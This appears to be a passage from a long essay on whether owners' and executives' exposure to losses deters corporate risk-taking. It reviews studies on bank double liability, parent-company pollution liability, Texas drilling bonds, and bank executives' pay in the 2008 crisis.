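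Where the reviewers could compare methods, the weaker studies generally found more deterrence. Studies that didn't control for other influences on offending reported stronger effects of punishment, as did most older studies compared with newer ones. Self-reports also tended to show more deterrence than official records, possibly because people overstate how much penalties affect them. But official records understate deterrence if stricter enforcement uncovers more offences.

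The narrower 2016 follow-up, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single intervention with a significant effect on companies, and this effect varied with the type of study. Combined interventions again had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The researchers recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by a mixture of other measures.

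The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which rates the reliability of such reviews, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the follow-up by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, was kinder to the follow-up. He thought corporate crime scholars would be surprised at how many useful studies it had found, though he too saw limits in the data for most of its tests. (Braithwaite is not a neutral judge, since the follow-up likens its recommendation to a strategy he advocates.)

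Little of this research is about disasters. In the 2014 review, almost half of the 159 effect sizes concerned environmental offences, 30% financial offences and about 7% workplace safety. Only one concerned consumer safety. A company can pay for most of these offences and survive, so the review's average effects are a poor guide to how it would treat a risk of causing more harm than it could pay for.

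### What convicted executives remember

Soltes (2016), in *Why They Do It*, doubts that executives usually weigh the penalty before they act, although economic theory treats them as if they do. He spent seven years talking and writing to nearly 50 prominent executives convicted of financial crimes. Soltes, who had been taught by Becker, told ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that he had expected to find careful cost-benefit reasoning, but he mostly didn't find it.

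One example is Sam Waksal, former head of the drug company ImClone. Waksal was worth hundreds of millions of dollars when he received bad test results and told his daughter to sell her ImClone shares, worth a couple of million dollars. Regulators routinely monitor such trades, and Waksal cannot explain why he did it.

Soltes thinks these executives knew right from wrong but didn't feel that they were hurting anyone. A man who would never take $5 from Soltes's wallet was willing to take $5,000 from his retirement account. Very few felt remorse. Soltes told Fortune (2016) that remorse is hard to feel for victims one has never seen. The executives also compared themselves with someone worse. Insider traders pointed to accounting fraud, accounting fraudsters to Ponzi schemes, and Ponzi schemers to bankers who had not been prosecuted.

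If Soltes is right about distance from victims, the Jena students may have taken so much care without any liability partly because their victims were in the same laboratory. Industrial disasters cause physical harm, which people are usually reluctant to inflict. But nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, and directors may feel as little about them as a fraudster feels about the members of a pension fund.

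Executives who don't weigh penalties may still respond to incentives. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, told Soltes, "I was doing exactly what I was incentivized to do." Soltes believes Enron was trying to follow the law in the most technical way possible, with lawyers looking for ways around each rule. Managers like these may respond more to an annual bonus than to a distant penalty.

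Soltes also points out that Becker offered his model to predict behaviour, not to describe how people think. Tougher penalties could reduce insider trading even if no executive weighed them against the gains, for example by leading companies to check their employees' trades.

The interviews have a selection problem too. All the executives Soltes interviewed had been convicted, so his sample left out those whom the threat of punishment had deterred. The interviewees were also describing decisions they had made years earlier, and may have found it easier to admit to thoughtlessness than to a calculated bet that failed.

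## When the law changed who bears the loss

Legislatures and courts have sometimes changed how much a company's owners stand to lose, while similar companies nearby stayed under the old rule. Economists treat these changes as natural experiments, mostly in banking and industrial pollution. The owners and managers studied had far more at stake than the students in Jena, and researchers could observe their actions instead of asking about them.

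### Bank shareholders who could lose twice

For over a century from 1817, most American bank shareholders had double liability, which gave them less protection than other investors. If a bank failed, someone who held shares with a par value (the amount originally paid in) of $100 could lose the shares and then owe up to another $100, which went to depositors and other creditors. In 1864, when Congress set up a system of national banks under the same rule, Senator Sherman said the rule was meant to keep stockholders and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations."

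Double liability also required little administration. Of the 39 states that eventually adopted it, 32 did so before they had a banking department. Shareholders couldn't escape liability by selling their shares once the bank was in trouble, and in some states a seller remained liable for up to a year if the buyer couldn't pay.

By the 1920s, shareholders of nationally chartered banks had double liability in every state, but some states gave shareholders of state-chartered banks ordinary limited liability, also called single liability. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference between states to study the Great Depression. The sample covers about 4,200 state-chartered banks in six states with single liability and six neighbours with double liability. Alabama, for example, is paired with Georgia.

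To make the comparison fairer, they chose pairs with both sides in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve banks responded to the crisis in different ways. The two sides also had similar failure rates among national banks, which suggests that the slump hit them about equally. They left out banks with no counterpart of similar size across the border.

Between the end of 1928 and February 1933, just under 29% of the double-liability banks closed, were taken over, or had to replace lost capital. The rate for single-liability banks was 8.4 percentage points higher, at about 37%, and it was higher in all eight pairs. If liability made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

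The extra liability was modest. An average bank in the sample owed depositors and other creditors $82 for every $100 of assets, which left $18 for shareholders. About half of a typical bank's equity was paid-in capital, so double liability could cost shareholders roughly another $9. Their possible loss rose by half, from $18 to about $27, and the rate of serious trouble was a little over a fifth lower.

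This money arrived only after a bank had failed, so it could not have kept the bank open, and the lower failure rate must have come from how people behaved. Capital requirements are harder to study because capital absorbs losses as well as making owners careful. In 1928, single-liability banks had no more debt and no less cash than the others. Aldunate and colleagues conclude that these banks took risks that didn't show on a balance sheet, either by making worse loans before the crash or by gambling once the first losses came in. Official reports on the closures support this, since overdue loans explained much more of the additional closures than bank runs did.

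The main weakness is that the 4,200 banks were in only twelve states. If the single-liability states were worse for banks in some unmeasured way, the comparison would wrongly attribute the effect to the liability rule. The researchers checked reserve requirements, lending restrictions, the quality of regulators and limits on branches, and found no consistent difference between the two groups. Controlling for all of these at once reduced the gap from 8.4 to 6.3 points. The researchers also used national banks, which had double liability on both sides of the border, to account for local conditions. The gap grew to 10 points but became less certain, with about a 10% probability of arising by chance.

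The result also depends on counting takeovers as failures. Takeovers made up most of the gap, and the gap in permanent closures alone was only 3.1 points. Counting takeovers seems reasonable, since the banks involved wrote down capital in 84% of those for which records exist.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether double liability made banks safer. Grossman (2001) compared whole states from 1892 to 1930 and found more failures under single liability in normal times but fewer during banking crises. Calomiris and Wilson (2004) looked at about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933 and found that those with limited liability had less volatile assets. Double liability might fail because depositors who expect a payout may stop watching the bank, or because rich people may refuse to own the shares, leaving them to people with nothing to lose. Martin Van Buren, a governor of New York and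 later US president, worried about the "low character" of such shareholders. The study by Aldunate and colleagues deserves more weight than the earlier ones because it is larger and more carefully matched, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

By the end of the Depression, more than a third of the commercial banks that existed in 1929 had disappeared. Double liability meant that thousands of shareholders received bills when they were already short of money, though many had played no part in running the banks. Their anger turned into a political movement, and after 1933 the states and Congress quickly repealed the rule and relied on deposit insurance and closer supervision instead.

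Double liability did not prevent the collapse, and more than a quarter of the double-liability banks in the sample got into trouble too. It also compensated depositors poorly, because shareholders often had to sell property before they could pay. But neither fact is strong evidence about deterrence. Courts enforced the rule, so shareholders still owed the money even when they paid late.

A better reason for caution is that bank managers and directors in the 1920s usually owned a lot of their bank's stock, so double liability threatened the people who approved the loans. It would deter risk-taking less at a company whose managers own little stock and have never met the shareholders.

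### Bankers who married at the right time

*For Richer, for Poorer*, by Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, uses changes in marriage law in nineteenth-century New England to isolate managers' own exposure to losses. A wife's property had traditionally passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. States then passed laws that protected the property of women who married afterwards. A banker who married after the law took effect could lose less of his household's wealth than a colleague who had married before it.

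Banks whose managers had less to lose made riskier loans and borrowed more relative to their capital. They also lost more capital after the Panic of 1873, a financial crisis that began a long depression.

Bankers who married later were probably also younger, so inexperience could explain some of this. But the effect was strongest for bankers whose wives came from richer families, as one would expect if the protected property mattered. This is some of the best evidence that personal exposure changes decisions, because the marriage laws did not alter the bank's own liability. The sums were also large for the household, unlike most fines on modern executives.

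### German savings banks lose their guarantee

Lenders' exposure to losses matters as well as owners'. Germany's public savings banks had government guarantees, so anyone who lent to them could ignore the risk of default. Trout lists a similar problem, "charity hazard", in which the prospect of a government rescue limits what a company can lose. In 2001, after a legal challenge, the German authorities and the European Commission agreed to end the guarantees.

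Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, compared the savings banks with German banks that had never had the guarantee. The savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, and the other banks showed no such change. Investors also demanded higher interest on the savings banks' bonds soon after the announcement.

The savings banks had no ordinary shareholders, so the pressure came from lenders, who now had a reason to care how the banks used the borrowed money. Lenders could put the same pressure on other companies, but only where they have not protected themselves with collateral.

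Savings banks served different customers from their private competitors, so a downturn might have affected the two groups differently even if the guarantee had stayed. The rise in bond yields is harder to explain by this difference in customers.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

A large company often runs a dangerous plant through a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary can't pay for the damage it does, limited liability usually protects the parent just as it protects an individual shareholder.

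Superfund, the 1980 American law on toxic sites, makes a site's owners and operators pay to clean it up, but it doesn't define "operator." Some federal appeals courts held a parent company responsible if it controlled its subsidiary or merely had the power to. Others made the parent pay only in cases of fraud or similar abuse. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* and ruled that a parent counts as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself.

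The ruling gave parent companies new protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using the pollution reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies. They could compare plants with the same parent in the same year, which rules out explanations such as a new chief executive who cared less about pollution.

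After the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put more toxic waste into the ground. Akey and Appel estimate an increase of 5 to 9 percent over five years, and a much larger one for plants with publicly traded parents. Waste from plants without a parent company in the database did not change, as expected, since the ruling should not have affected them.

The plants seem to have saved money on prevention. They became 15 to 17 percent less likely to modify equipment or production processes to reduce waste, but their output and employment did not change noticeably. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health and from parents that were close to distress or already had cleanup bills. This fits the judgment-proof model well, because the ruling mattered only if the subsidiary could not pay, so a healthy subsidiary had no new reason to pollute.

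The headline figure of "5 to 9 percent" can't be read as an increase in pounds of waste, which is a serious problem. Nearly 85% of the records showed no ground pollution. Such lopsided data is usually analysed by taking logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, so the researchers first added one pound to every record. The figure is a change relative to the average of these logarithms.

Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) showed in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* that adding one in this way can give an estimate the wrong sign. They reanalysed one result from each of six finance papers, including this one, using a method that allows zeros. All six estimates changed markedly, and three changed sign.

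The yes-or-no measures are safer to rely on because they need no logarithms. One is the drop in process changes. Another is whether a plant put any of a given chemical into the ground, which became about 3 percentage points more likely for plants with publicly traded parents. For all plants together, the increase was only 0.8 points and was not statistically significant in the stricter version of the test. Companies probably spent less on prevention, but the amount of extra pollution is uncertain.

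Investors may also have noticed the change. Shares in parent companies with many plants in the affected regions gained about 1% in the days after the Supreme Court heard the case. However, the gain was not clear in the shortest period studied, and the announcement of the decision had no effect. Investors could have guessed the decision from the judges' questions at the hearing, but the stock market evidence is the weakest part of the study.

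Ohlrogge, in *Bankruptcy Claim Dischargeability and Public Externalities*, studied a change in the opposite direction, which increased companies' exposure to cleanup costs. Bankruptcy normally cancels many of a company's old debts. In 2009, in a case against Apex Oil, the federal appeals court covering Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin ruled that a duty to clean up pollution could survive bankruptcy. Plants in the affected states then polluted less than plants elsewhere. Because this was a single ruling in three states, some other local change may have coincided with it, and 2009 was also a year of deep recession. Still, a general trend in pollution is unlikely to explain both this result and the one from the change that reduced exposure.

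### Oil drillers who had to find a backer

A duty that survives bankruptcy is worth little if the company has closed and has no assets. In Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), Kelli Norfleet, a lawyer interviewed about the pollution in Midland, Texas, said that there often isn't much money left by the time a bankruptcy gets to environmental costs.

A state can instead demand the money before drilling starts. A company can post a bond, a sum that it deposits or another firm guarantees, and the state can draw on it if the company leaves damage behind. In 2001, Texas tightened its rules to require oil and gas drillers to have outside cover for damage they could not pay for themselves.

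Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared small drillers with large ones before and after the change. Large drillers could already pay for most of the damage they were likely to cause, so the rule should have affected them much less. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often after June 2001, while large drillers carried on as before.

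The cover providers charged each driller according to its finances and safety record, so a careless driller paid more or could not get cover. In theory, compulsory cover improves safety only if providers price it this way.

Much of the improvement came from companies leaving the industry. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records went out of business. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Trout distinguishes between how carefully a company works and how much of the dangerous work it does. The Texas rule seems to have changed both, so the main effect of bonds may not be to make careless companies careful.

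The rule drove small firms out of business, and some of their owners may have been competent people who couldn't raise the money. But it isn't obvious that a driller is worth saving if it can make a profit only by leaving its cleanup bill to the public. Boomhower found that the production that disappeared altogether was expensive to extract and may have cost society more than it was worth. The companies that left were also the ones with the worst records, roughly those a regulator would have chosen to remove.

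Small drillers differ from large ones in more than their ability to pay, which also weakens the comparison. A drop in the oil price, for example, could force out small, high-cost producers without any new rule. But the departures were concentrated among the worst polluters, so a price drop is less likely to explain all of them.

Requiring bonds remains politically difficult. Oil & Gas Journal's *Insights* describes onshore bonding requirements that vary widely between states and heavily strain operators' cash flow. The Trump administration withdrew a 2024 federal bonding rule in 2025.

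### Moving the danger somewhere poorer

Companies can respond to liability without becoming safer. If a dangerous task could bankrupt a large company, the company can hire a small one that has little to lose.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for this pattern across American industries and found that small companies became more common where workers faced long-term hazards, such as exposure to cancer-causing substances. They argued that large companies were shedding the work to avoid future claims. The study compared industries and was not a natural experiment, so changes in technology or demand could also have favoured small companies where these hazards were present. The motive is plausible, though, because shipping companies and cargo owners started taking steps to protect themselves when it became clear that the Oil Pollution Act of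 1990 would effectively remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in American waters.

In Texas drilling, work instead moved from small companies to large ones, probably because of the bond requirement. If liability stops when a company runs out of money, poor companies can charge less for dangerous work. They lose that advantage once every company has to prove it has the money to cover its liability. A government that raises liability without requiring that proof might therefore shift the same dangerous work to companies that can't pay for accidents.

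### How much difference exposure made

The effects all point in the direction that theory predicts, but they are hard to compare because the studies measured such different things.

| Change | What happened | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| US bank shareholders had single instead of double liability | 29% more banks in serious trouble | Only twelve states |
| New England bankers' household wealth gained protection | Riskier loans and larger losses | Protected bankers were probably younger |
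| German savings banks lost their guarantee | Less lending to the riskiest borrowers | Different customers from other banks |
| US parent companies gained protection from cleanup bills | 15–17% fewer process changes to cut waste; probably more pollution | Pollution estimate depends on the statistical method |
| Cleanup duties survived bankruptcy in three US states | Less pollution | One ruling, during a recession |
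| Texas drillers needed outside cover | Fewer violations by small drillers, and the worst ones left | Small and large drillers differ in other ways |

The banking effect looks larger than the pollution effect, which makes sense because bank owners were more likely to have to pay. Bank failure was a common danger in the Depression, while a subsidiary in the pollution study had only about a 0.2% chance of closing in a given year. The average Superfund cleanup cost $43 million. Even if every closure had left a bill of that size unpaid, the Bestfoods ruling would have saved parents an average of about $86,000 a year per plant, so it isn't surprising that most plants barely reacted and that the weak ones reacted most.

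None of these changes eliminated the problem. Banks with double liability still failed in large numbers, and plants polluted under both versions of the Superfund rule. Readers can be fairly confident that owners' losses matter, but there is reason not to rely on those losses alone. A rule that raised bank owners' possible losses by half reduced serious trouble by only about a fifth.

These studies are still the strongest evidence available that exposure to losses changes behaviour, because the companies weren't selected for their conduct, as they are in prosecutions. The Supreme Court's Bestfoods decision didn't single out careless chemical plants, and Alabama's single-liability rule didn't single out reckless banks. The studies also have different weaknesses. For example, an unmeasured difference between Alabama and Georgia can't explain what happened to Texas drillers seventy years later.

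### When the harm is larger than any owner's wealth

The same evidence is less useful for understanding catastrophes, which are rare, because natural experiments need outcomes that happen often. About a third of the banks in the Depression sample got into trouble, and the plants reported their pollution every year.

The share of the loss that the law could shift also differed. If the average Depression bank lost $30 of its $100 in assets, its creditors would be $12 short, and double liability could cover up to $9 of that. Parent companies could often have paid a $43 million cleanup bill in full. In both cases, the law could move most of the loss back to the people who had taken the risk.

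The $100 billion company in the earlier example refused to spend $2 billion a year to halve its 1% yearly chance of a $1,000 billion disaster. If courts could collect another $100 billion from its shareholders, and all of them could pay, the shareholders would have $200 billion at stake. (Liability based on par value would add almost nothing, since par value today is often a fraction of a cent per share.) The safeguard would then be worth $1 billion a year to them, so they would still refuse to spend $2 billion on it. To break even, they would need $400 billion at stake, which means being liable for three times the value of their shares on top of losing the shares themselves.

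More exposure could still help if the same precaution prevents both small accidents and large ones. A driller that maintains its equipment to avoid fines for minor leaks may also avoid a blowout. But this benefit doesn't extend to safeguards that matter only in the worst case.

Rare disasters pose another problem for bonds and insurance. The firms that backed Texas drillers could look at years of violations to decide whom to trust, but a company that might cause an unprecedented disaster can have a spotless record until it happens.

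## What bank executives and shareholders lost in 2008

In 2008, a kind of disaster too rare to study with natural experiments hit many companies at once. American banks had lent heavily against houses or bought bonds backed by home loans, and several of the largest collapsed after house prices fell. The crisis hurt people around the world who had no say in those decisions. The banks' shareholders and chief executives also had a lot to lose, and researchers still disagree about why this did not make them more careful.

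### Three collapses

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks with large holdings of mortgage bonds. American International Group (AIG) was an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on such bonds.

| Firm | What happened in 2008 | Shareholders | Creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | JPMorgan bought it in March, with help from the Federal Reserve | Got $10 a share, about 6% of the January 2007 peak | Got all their money back |
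| Lehman Brothers | It filed for bankruptcy in September | Lost everything | Got part of their money back, over many years |
| AIG | The government lent it $85 billion the day after Lehman failed, and took almost 80% of the company | Lost more than 95% of their shares' value in a year | Got all their money back |

Shareholders lost nearly everything at all three firms, but creditors lost money only at Lehman. When German savings banks lost their state guarantee, lenders began to charge them for risk. American investment banks never had a formal guarantee, but anyone who lent to Lehman after March 2008 had seen Bear Stearns's creditors avoid losses.

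Long-standing shareholders who sold near the peak made large gains. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) shows that both investment banks' share prices quadrupled between January 2000 and January 2007.

The three collapses show that the prospect of ruin isn't always enough to prevent it, but they don't show whether that prospect restrained other banks. Finding out would require comparing banks whose leaders had more to lose with banks whose leaders had less.

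### Did executives with more to lose run safer banks?

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) made this comparison in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, using complete data on the chief executives of 95 large American lenders with combined assets of $12.3 trillion. The sample included investment banks but excluded pure brokers and insurers such as AIG. By December 2008, other companies had bought 12 of the 95, and 6 had been delisted for bankruptcy or for breaking stock exchange rules.

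At the end of 2006, these banks owed about $92 for every $100 of assets, compared with $82 for the average Depression bank in the double liability study. Their shareholders did not have double liability.

The median chief executive held a stake of $35.6 million in shares and options, about eight times a year's pay. The largest stakes belonged to James Cayne of Bear Stearns ($1,062 million) and Richard Fuld of Lehman ($911.5 million).

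Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each executive's incentives mainly by how many dollars the executive gained or lost when the bank's share price moved by 1%, which was about $468,000 for the median executive. They also looked at the percentage of the bank that the executive owned, the size of the cash bonus relative to salary, and how much the executive's options would gain in value if the share price became more volatile. They compared these measures with the return on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008, and with its profits over roughly the same period.

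The banks whose leaders had the most at stake did not come through the crisis best, as they should have if a personal stake makes executives cautious. A bank whose chief executive had nearly five times as much at stake in the share price as another bank's chief executive typically had a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' money in the bank) 10.5 points lower.

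The evidence for the result on share returns is weak. It was significant only at the 10% level after the researchers allowed for the bank's size and other characteristics. It was somewhat stronger when they left out the investment banks, so it doesn't depend on Cayne and Fuld. The results for the percentage of the bank that the executive owned were in the same direction, but most were not statistically significant. Cash bonuses and sensitivity to volatility had no reliable connection with performance once the researchers allowed for other differences.

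Risk-taking may also have increased the value of chief executives' stakes, rather than the other way round. The study valued each stake at the end of 2006, near the top of the boom. By then, a bank that had spent years accumulating risky mortgages might have had a high share price, which would have made its chief executive richer. This would help explain why the dollar value of the stake gave clearer results than the percentage owned, which depends much less on the share price. The researchers controlled for the share return in 2006 but not in earlier years, so ownership could have made executives somewhat more cautious without the results showing it.

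Still, the study does not support the idea that executives' wealth kept their banks safe. Its findings fit better with the competing prediction that the option-like value of shares cancels out an executive's caution. If owning shares made executives slightly more careful, the effect was too small to notice in the worst banking crisis since the Depression.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz estimate that the average bank chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares that had been worth $61.5 million at the end of 2006. The median loss was $5.1 million, about twice the median executive's annual pay. More than three-quarters of the executives reported no share sales in 2007 and 2008 apart from those linked to options, and the researchers found none who had hedged against a fall in the share price. They conclude that the executives mistakenly believed the risks they took would be good for shareholders.

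### What Cayne and Fuld had already taken out

After Bear Stearns collapsed, Cayne sold his 5.6 million shares for $61 million. They had been worth $963 million fourteen months earlier. Fuld's 10.8 million Lehman shares were worth $931 million at their peak. He sold about 3 million of them for around 20 cents each on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

Many commentators took these losses as proof that pay could not have encouraged recklessness. Bebchuk and colleagues pointed out that the commentators had counted only the shares the two men still held at the end. They used company filings to calculate how much cash each bank's top five executives had received since 2000, excluding base salaries. The table gives the results for the two chief executives, in 2009 dollars. The last row subtracts what each man's holdings were worth at the start.

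| 2000 to 2008, in millions | Cayne (Bear Stearns) | Fuld (Lehman) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $88 | $62 |
| Sales of shares and options, after costs | $289 | $461 |
| Value left after the collapse | $12 | $0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | $388 | $523 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | $360 | $301 |
| Net gain | $28 | $222 |

The top five executives at Bear Stearns together made a net gain of about $660 million, and the top five at Lehman made one of about $410 million. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses it had paid for profits that later vanished.

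In *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, Bhagat and Bolton estimate that Fuld took out $485 million in salary, bonuses and net share sales but lost $796 million on his shares in 2008, a net loss of $311 million. Their result is very different from that of Bebchuk and colleagues, mostly because the two calculations have different starting points. Bebchuk and colleagues compare Fuld's finances with what they were in 2000, while Bhagat and Bolton count the disappearance of his boom-time gains as a loss.

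Deterrence depends on how Fuld would have done if he had run Lehman more cautiously, which neither starting point shows and nobody knows. But the table allows a rough estimate of how much he would have needed to earn to do as well. To end up with $523 million, a cautious Fuld would have needed to keep his original $301 million and collect about $25 million a year on top of his salary for nine years. The average chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample earned $7.8 million in 2006. The head of a large investment bank could expect more than that, but Fuld quite possibly made more money by running Lehman into bankruptcy than he would have made by keeping it safe.

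The same calculation gives the opposite result for Cayne. To do as well, he would have needed only about $3 million a year on top of his original holdings, which a cautious Bear Stearns could easily have paid him. His $28 million gain was a return of less than 1% a year, and without the bonuses he would have lost money. On purely financial grounds he should have been careful, but Bear Stearns still failed six months before Lehman did.

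### Did they know?

One common explanation for the banks' risk-taking is that executives knowingly gambled, expecting to keep the winnings and leave most of the losses to others. Another is that they failed to see the danger.

Bhagat and Bolton favour the first explanation. They describe a trading strategy that has five chances in six of earning $500 million in a given year, and one chance in six of losing $5 billion. It loses an average of about $417 million a year, so an honest manager would reject it. But if investors think the bad outcome would cost only $1 billion, they will expect an average gain of $250 million a year, and the share price will rise. A chief executive who knows the truth can collect bonuses and sell shares until the loss occurs, and there is a 48% chance that it won't occur in the first four years.

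To test this, Bhagat and Bolton studied the chief executives of 14 large financial firms, including the three in the table of collapses. They reasoned that executives who knowingly gambled would make money over several years while long-term shareholders lost it, and that honest executives would lose money along with their shareholders. As a group, the executives took out $2,662 million in cash pay and net share sales from 2000 to 2008 and lost $2,013 million on their holdings in 2008, for a net gain of $649 million.

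This result depends heavily on the starting year. If the count begins in 2004, when house prices were rising fastest, the same executives were $412 million behind. Coming out ahead also shows only that the executives could have profited from gambling, not that they knew they were gambling. An executive who sincerely believed in the bank would have collected the same bonuses in the good years, and would probably have sold some shares too, since few people want their whole fortune in one company.

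Over the nine years, the typical chief executive of the 14 firms sold shares worth about 60% of his initial holdings, after subtracting purchases. The figure was about 4% at 37 lenders that took no money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's fund for rescuing banks. Shareholders in those 37 lenders also did much better. Executives who keep their shares may take better care of the bank, but the 14 firms were also far larger and may have paid more in shares, which would have given their executives more to sell.

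The timing of the sales is also inconclusive. Fuld sold the most in 2005 and 2006, which together brought in 45% of his nine-year total, but he kept at least 4.6 million shares that had already vested (become fully his) until the bankruptcy. Cayne sold much less in 2006 and 2007 than he had in 2003. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that neither man expected an imminent collapse. They argue that bonuses and regular share sales gave executives a reason to tolerate a high risk of disaster at some unknown date, but they say they haven't shown that anybody acted on it.

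### Mortgage traders buying houses

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public property records to study how people in the mortgage bond business spent their own money on homes. They took 400 names from the guest list of the industry's main conference in early 2006. These were mostly middle managers who bought, sold and priced mortgage bonds, so they should have been among the first to notice a problem.

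For comparison, the researchers picked 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. The analysts were useful because they worked for similar firms and also earned big bonuses during the boom.

A mortgage trader who expected house prices to crash would have sold a home, or at least put off buying a second one. The table shows the figures for 2005, near the height of the boom.

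| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Mortgage bond managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought an extra home or moved to a costlier one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The bond managers bought homes when prices were near their peak. They bought more than the analysts did, and the difference was unlikely to be chance, even after allowing for age and for how many people already owned several homes. The difference between the bond managers and the lawyers was less certain. The gap between bond managers and analysts was larger in Southern California, where the boom and bust were more extreme than in New York, but few people in the sample lived in Southern California. Over the whole decade, the bond managers' home investments did significantly worse than those of the other two groups.

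The bond managers' pay rose faster than the analysts' during the boom, so some of them may have had more to spend. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers bought cheaper houses relative to their incomes, as people might if they expected the bonuses to stop. The managers were also quicker to sell these homes after the crash, perhaps because they had counted on income that didn't last. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had bet against the housing market in some other way, but such bets were difficult and expensive.

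This is fairly strong evidence that middle managers, at least, did not knowingly gamble. Bank executives seem unlikely to have known more than their staff, since they were further from the mortgages and held on to so many shares in their own banks.

Some evidence suggests that people inside the banks saw the danger. The official inquiry into the crisis wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", and emails uncovered in later lawsuits show that people who created mortgage bonds called them garbage. But someone can know that a particular bond is garbage, and cheat a customer by selling it, without expecting house prices to fall across the whole country or the bank to collapse.

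Incentives may have mattered less directly, by shaping what people believed. A trader whose bonus depends on selling mortgage bonds has little reason to look for bad news about mortgages. Joseph Cassano, who was involved with the AIG unit that insured such bonds, told investors in August 2007 that it was hard to imagine losing even $1 on them, and he may well have meant it. Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish optimism driven by incentives from an ordinary mistake.

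### Whose money was it?

These researchers mostly disagree about whether executives served their shareholders. Their argument leaves out a possibility that matters to people outside the bank, that executives could have served shareholders faithfully by gambling with the money of depositors, lenders and taxpayers. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge this problem in the case of deposit insurance. They also found that banks tended to perform worse when executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders', as one would expect if executives were gambling in this way.

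The same pattern would also appear if optimistic executives held more shares. The house purchases are evidence against any explanation that assumes people understood the odds, regardless of who would bear the losses. But shareholders and lenders can push a bank to take dangerous risks even if nobody inside it is knowingly gambling at others' expense. If creditors don't charge more for lending to a risky bank, and the share price rises with every profitable quarter, executives see only signs that their strategy is working.

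### A different remedy for each mistake

If executives understood the risks and were taking their money out anyway, the remedy is to make them wait for it. Bear Stearns and Lehman already generally barred executives from selling share awards for five years. This had little effect on people who had been at the top for a decade, because they could sell another old award each year. Lehman also granted options that executives could usually cash in much sooner. Bhagat and Bolton would pay bonuses only in shares and options that executives can't sell or exercise until two to four years after leaving the job. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest either clawing back bonuses or holding back part of each one in case the profits behind it disappear.

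Making executives wait to sell their shares does less good if they were gambling on behalf of shareholders, because it ties them more closely to the people who gain from the gamble. In that case, creditors need to bear more of the losses so that they charge for the risk, or shareholders need to provide more of the bank's funding. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite theoretical arguments that firms with as much debt as banks should link pay less tightly to the share price, for the same reason.

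Penalties do little to deter executives who honestly fail to see the danger, because they don't expect to be penalized. Cayne and Fuld each had about a billion dollars at stake, which gave them a strong reason to find out what could destroy their banks, and it is hard to believe that another billion would have made the difference. A larger penalty might still encourage some executives to pay for better information. But a limit on borrowing, or an outside inspector with the power to overrule executives, is a more dependable safeguard because it works even when the executives are wrong. Inspectors can be wrong too, and during a boom they may miss the same dangers as the people trading mortgages.

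Requiring banks to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money helps in all three cases. The extra money gives shareholders more to lose and absorbs unforeseen losses. Among the deposit-taking banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, those with more capital in 2006 did better in the crisis. Bhagat and Bolton also recommend this requirement, because shares stop motivating anyone to be careful as their value approaches zero.

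### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Bankers in 2023 already knew that a bank could fail and its shareholders could lose their investment. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, one of the lenders in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, had survived 2008. It later put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed within two days of announcing a loss.

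Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders were left with nothing. Depositors got everything back because the government decided to protect them all, even though most of their money was above the deposit insurance limit. The chief executive, Greg Becker, had received about $9.9 million in pay for 2022. Less than two weeks before the failure, he sold shares worth about $3.6 million under a trading plan he had set up a month earlier, in January 2023. The sale looks terrible in hindsight, but the plan's timing makes it weak evidence that he saw the collapse coming.

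A Federal Reserve review found that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, and took no account of risk. Bebchuk and colleagues had made much the same complaint about Bear Stearns and Lehman. But the danger was different, and executives who had learned from 2008 to fear bad mortgages could have thought government-backed bonds were the safe choice.

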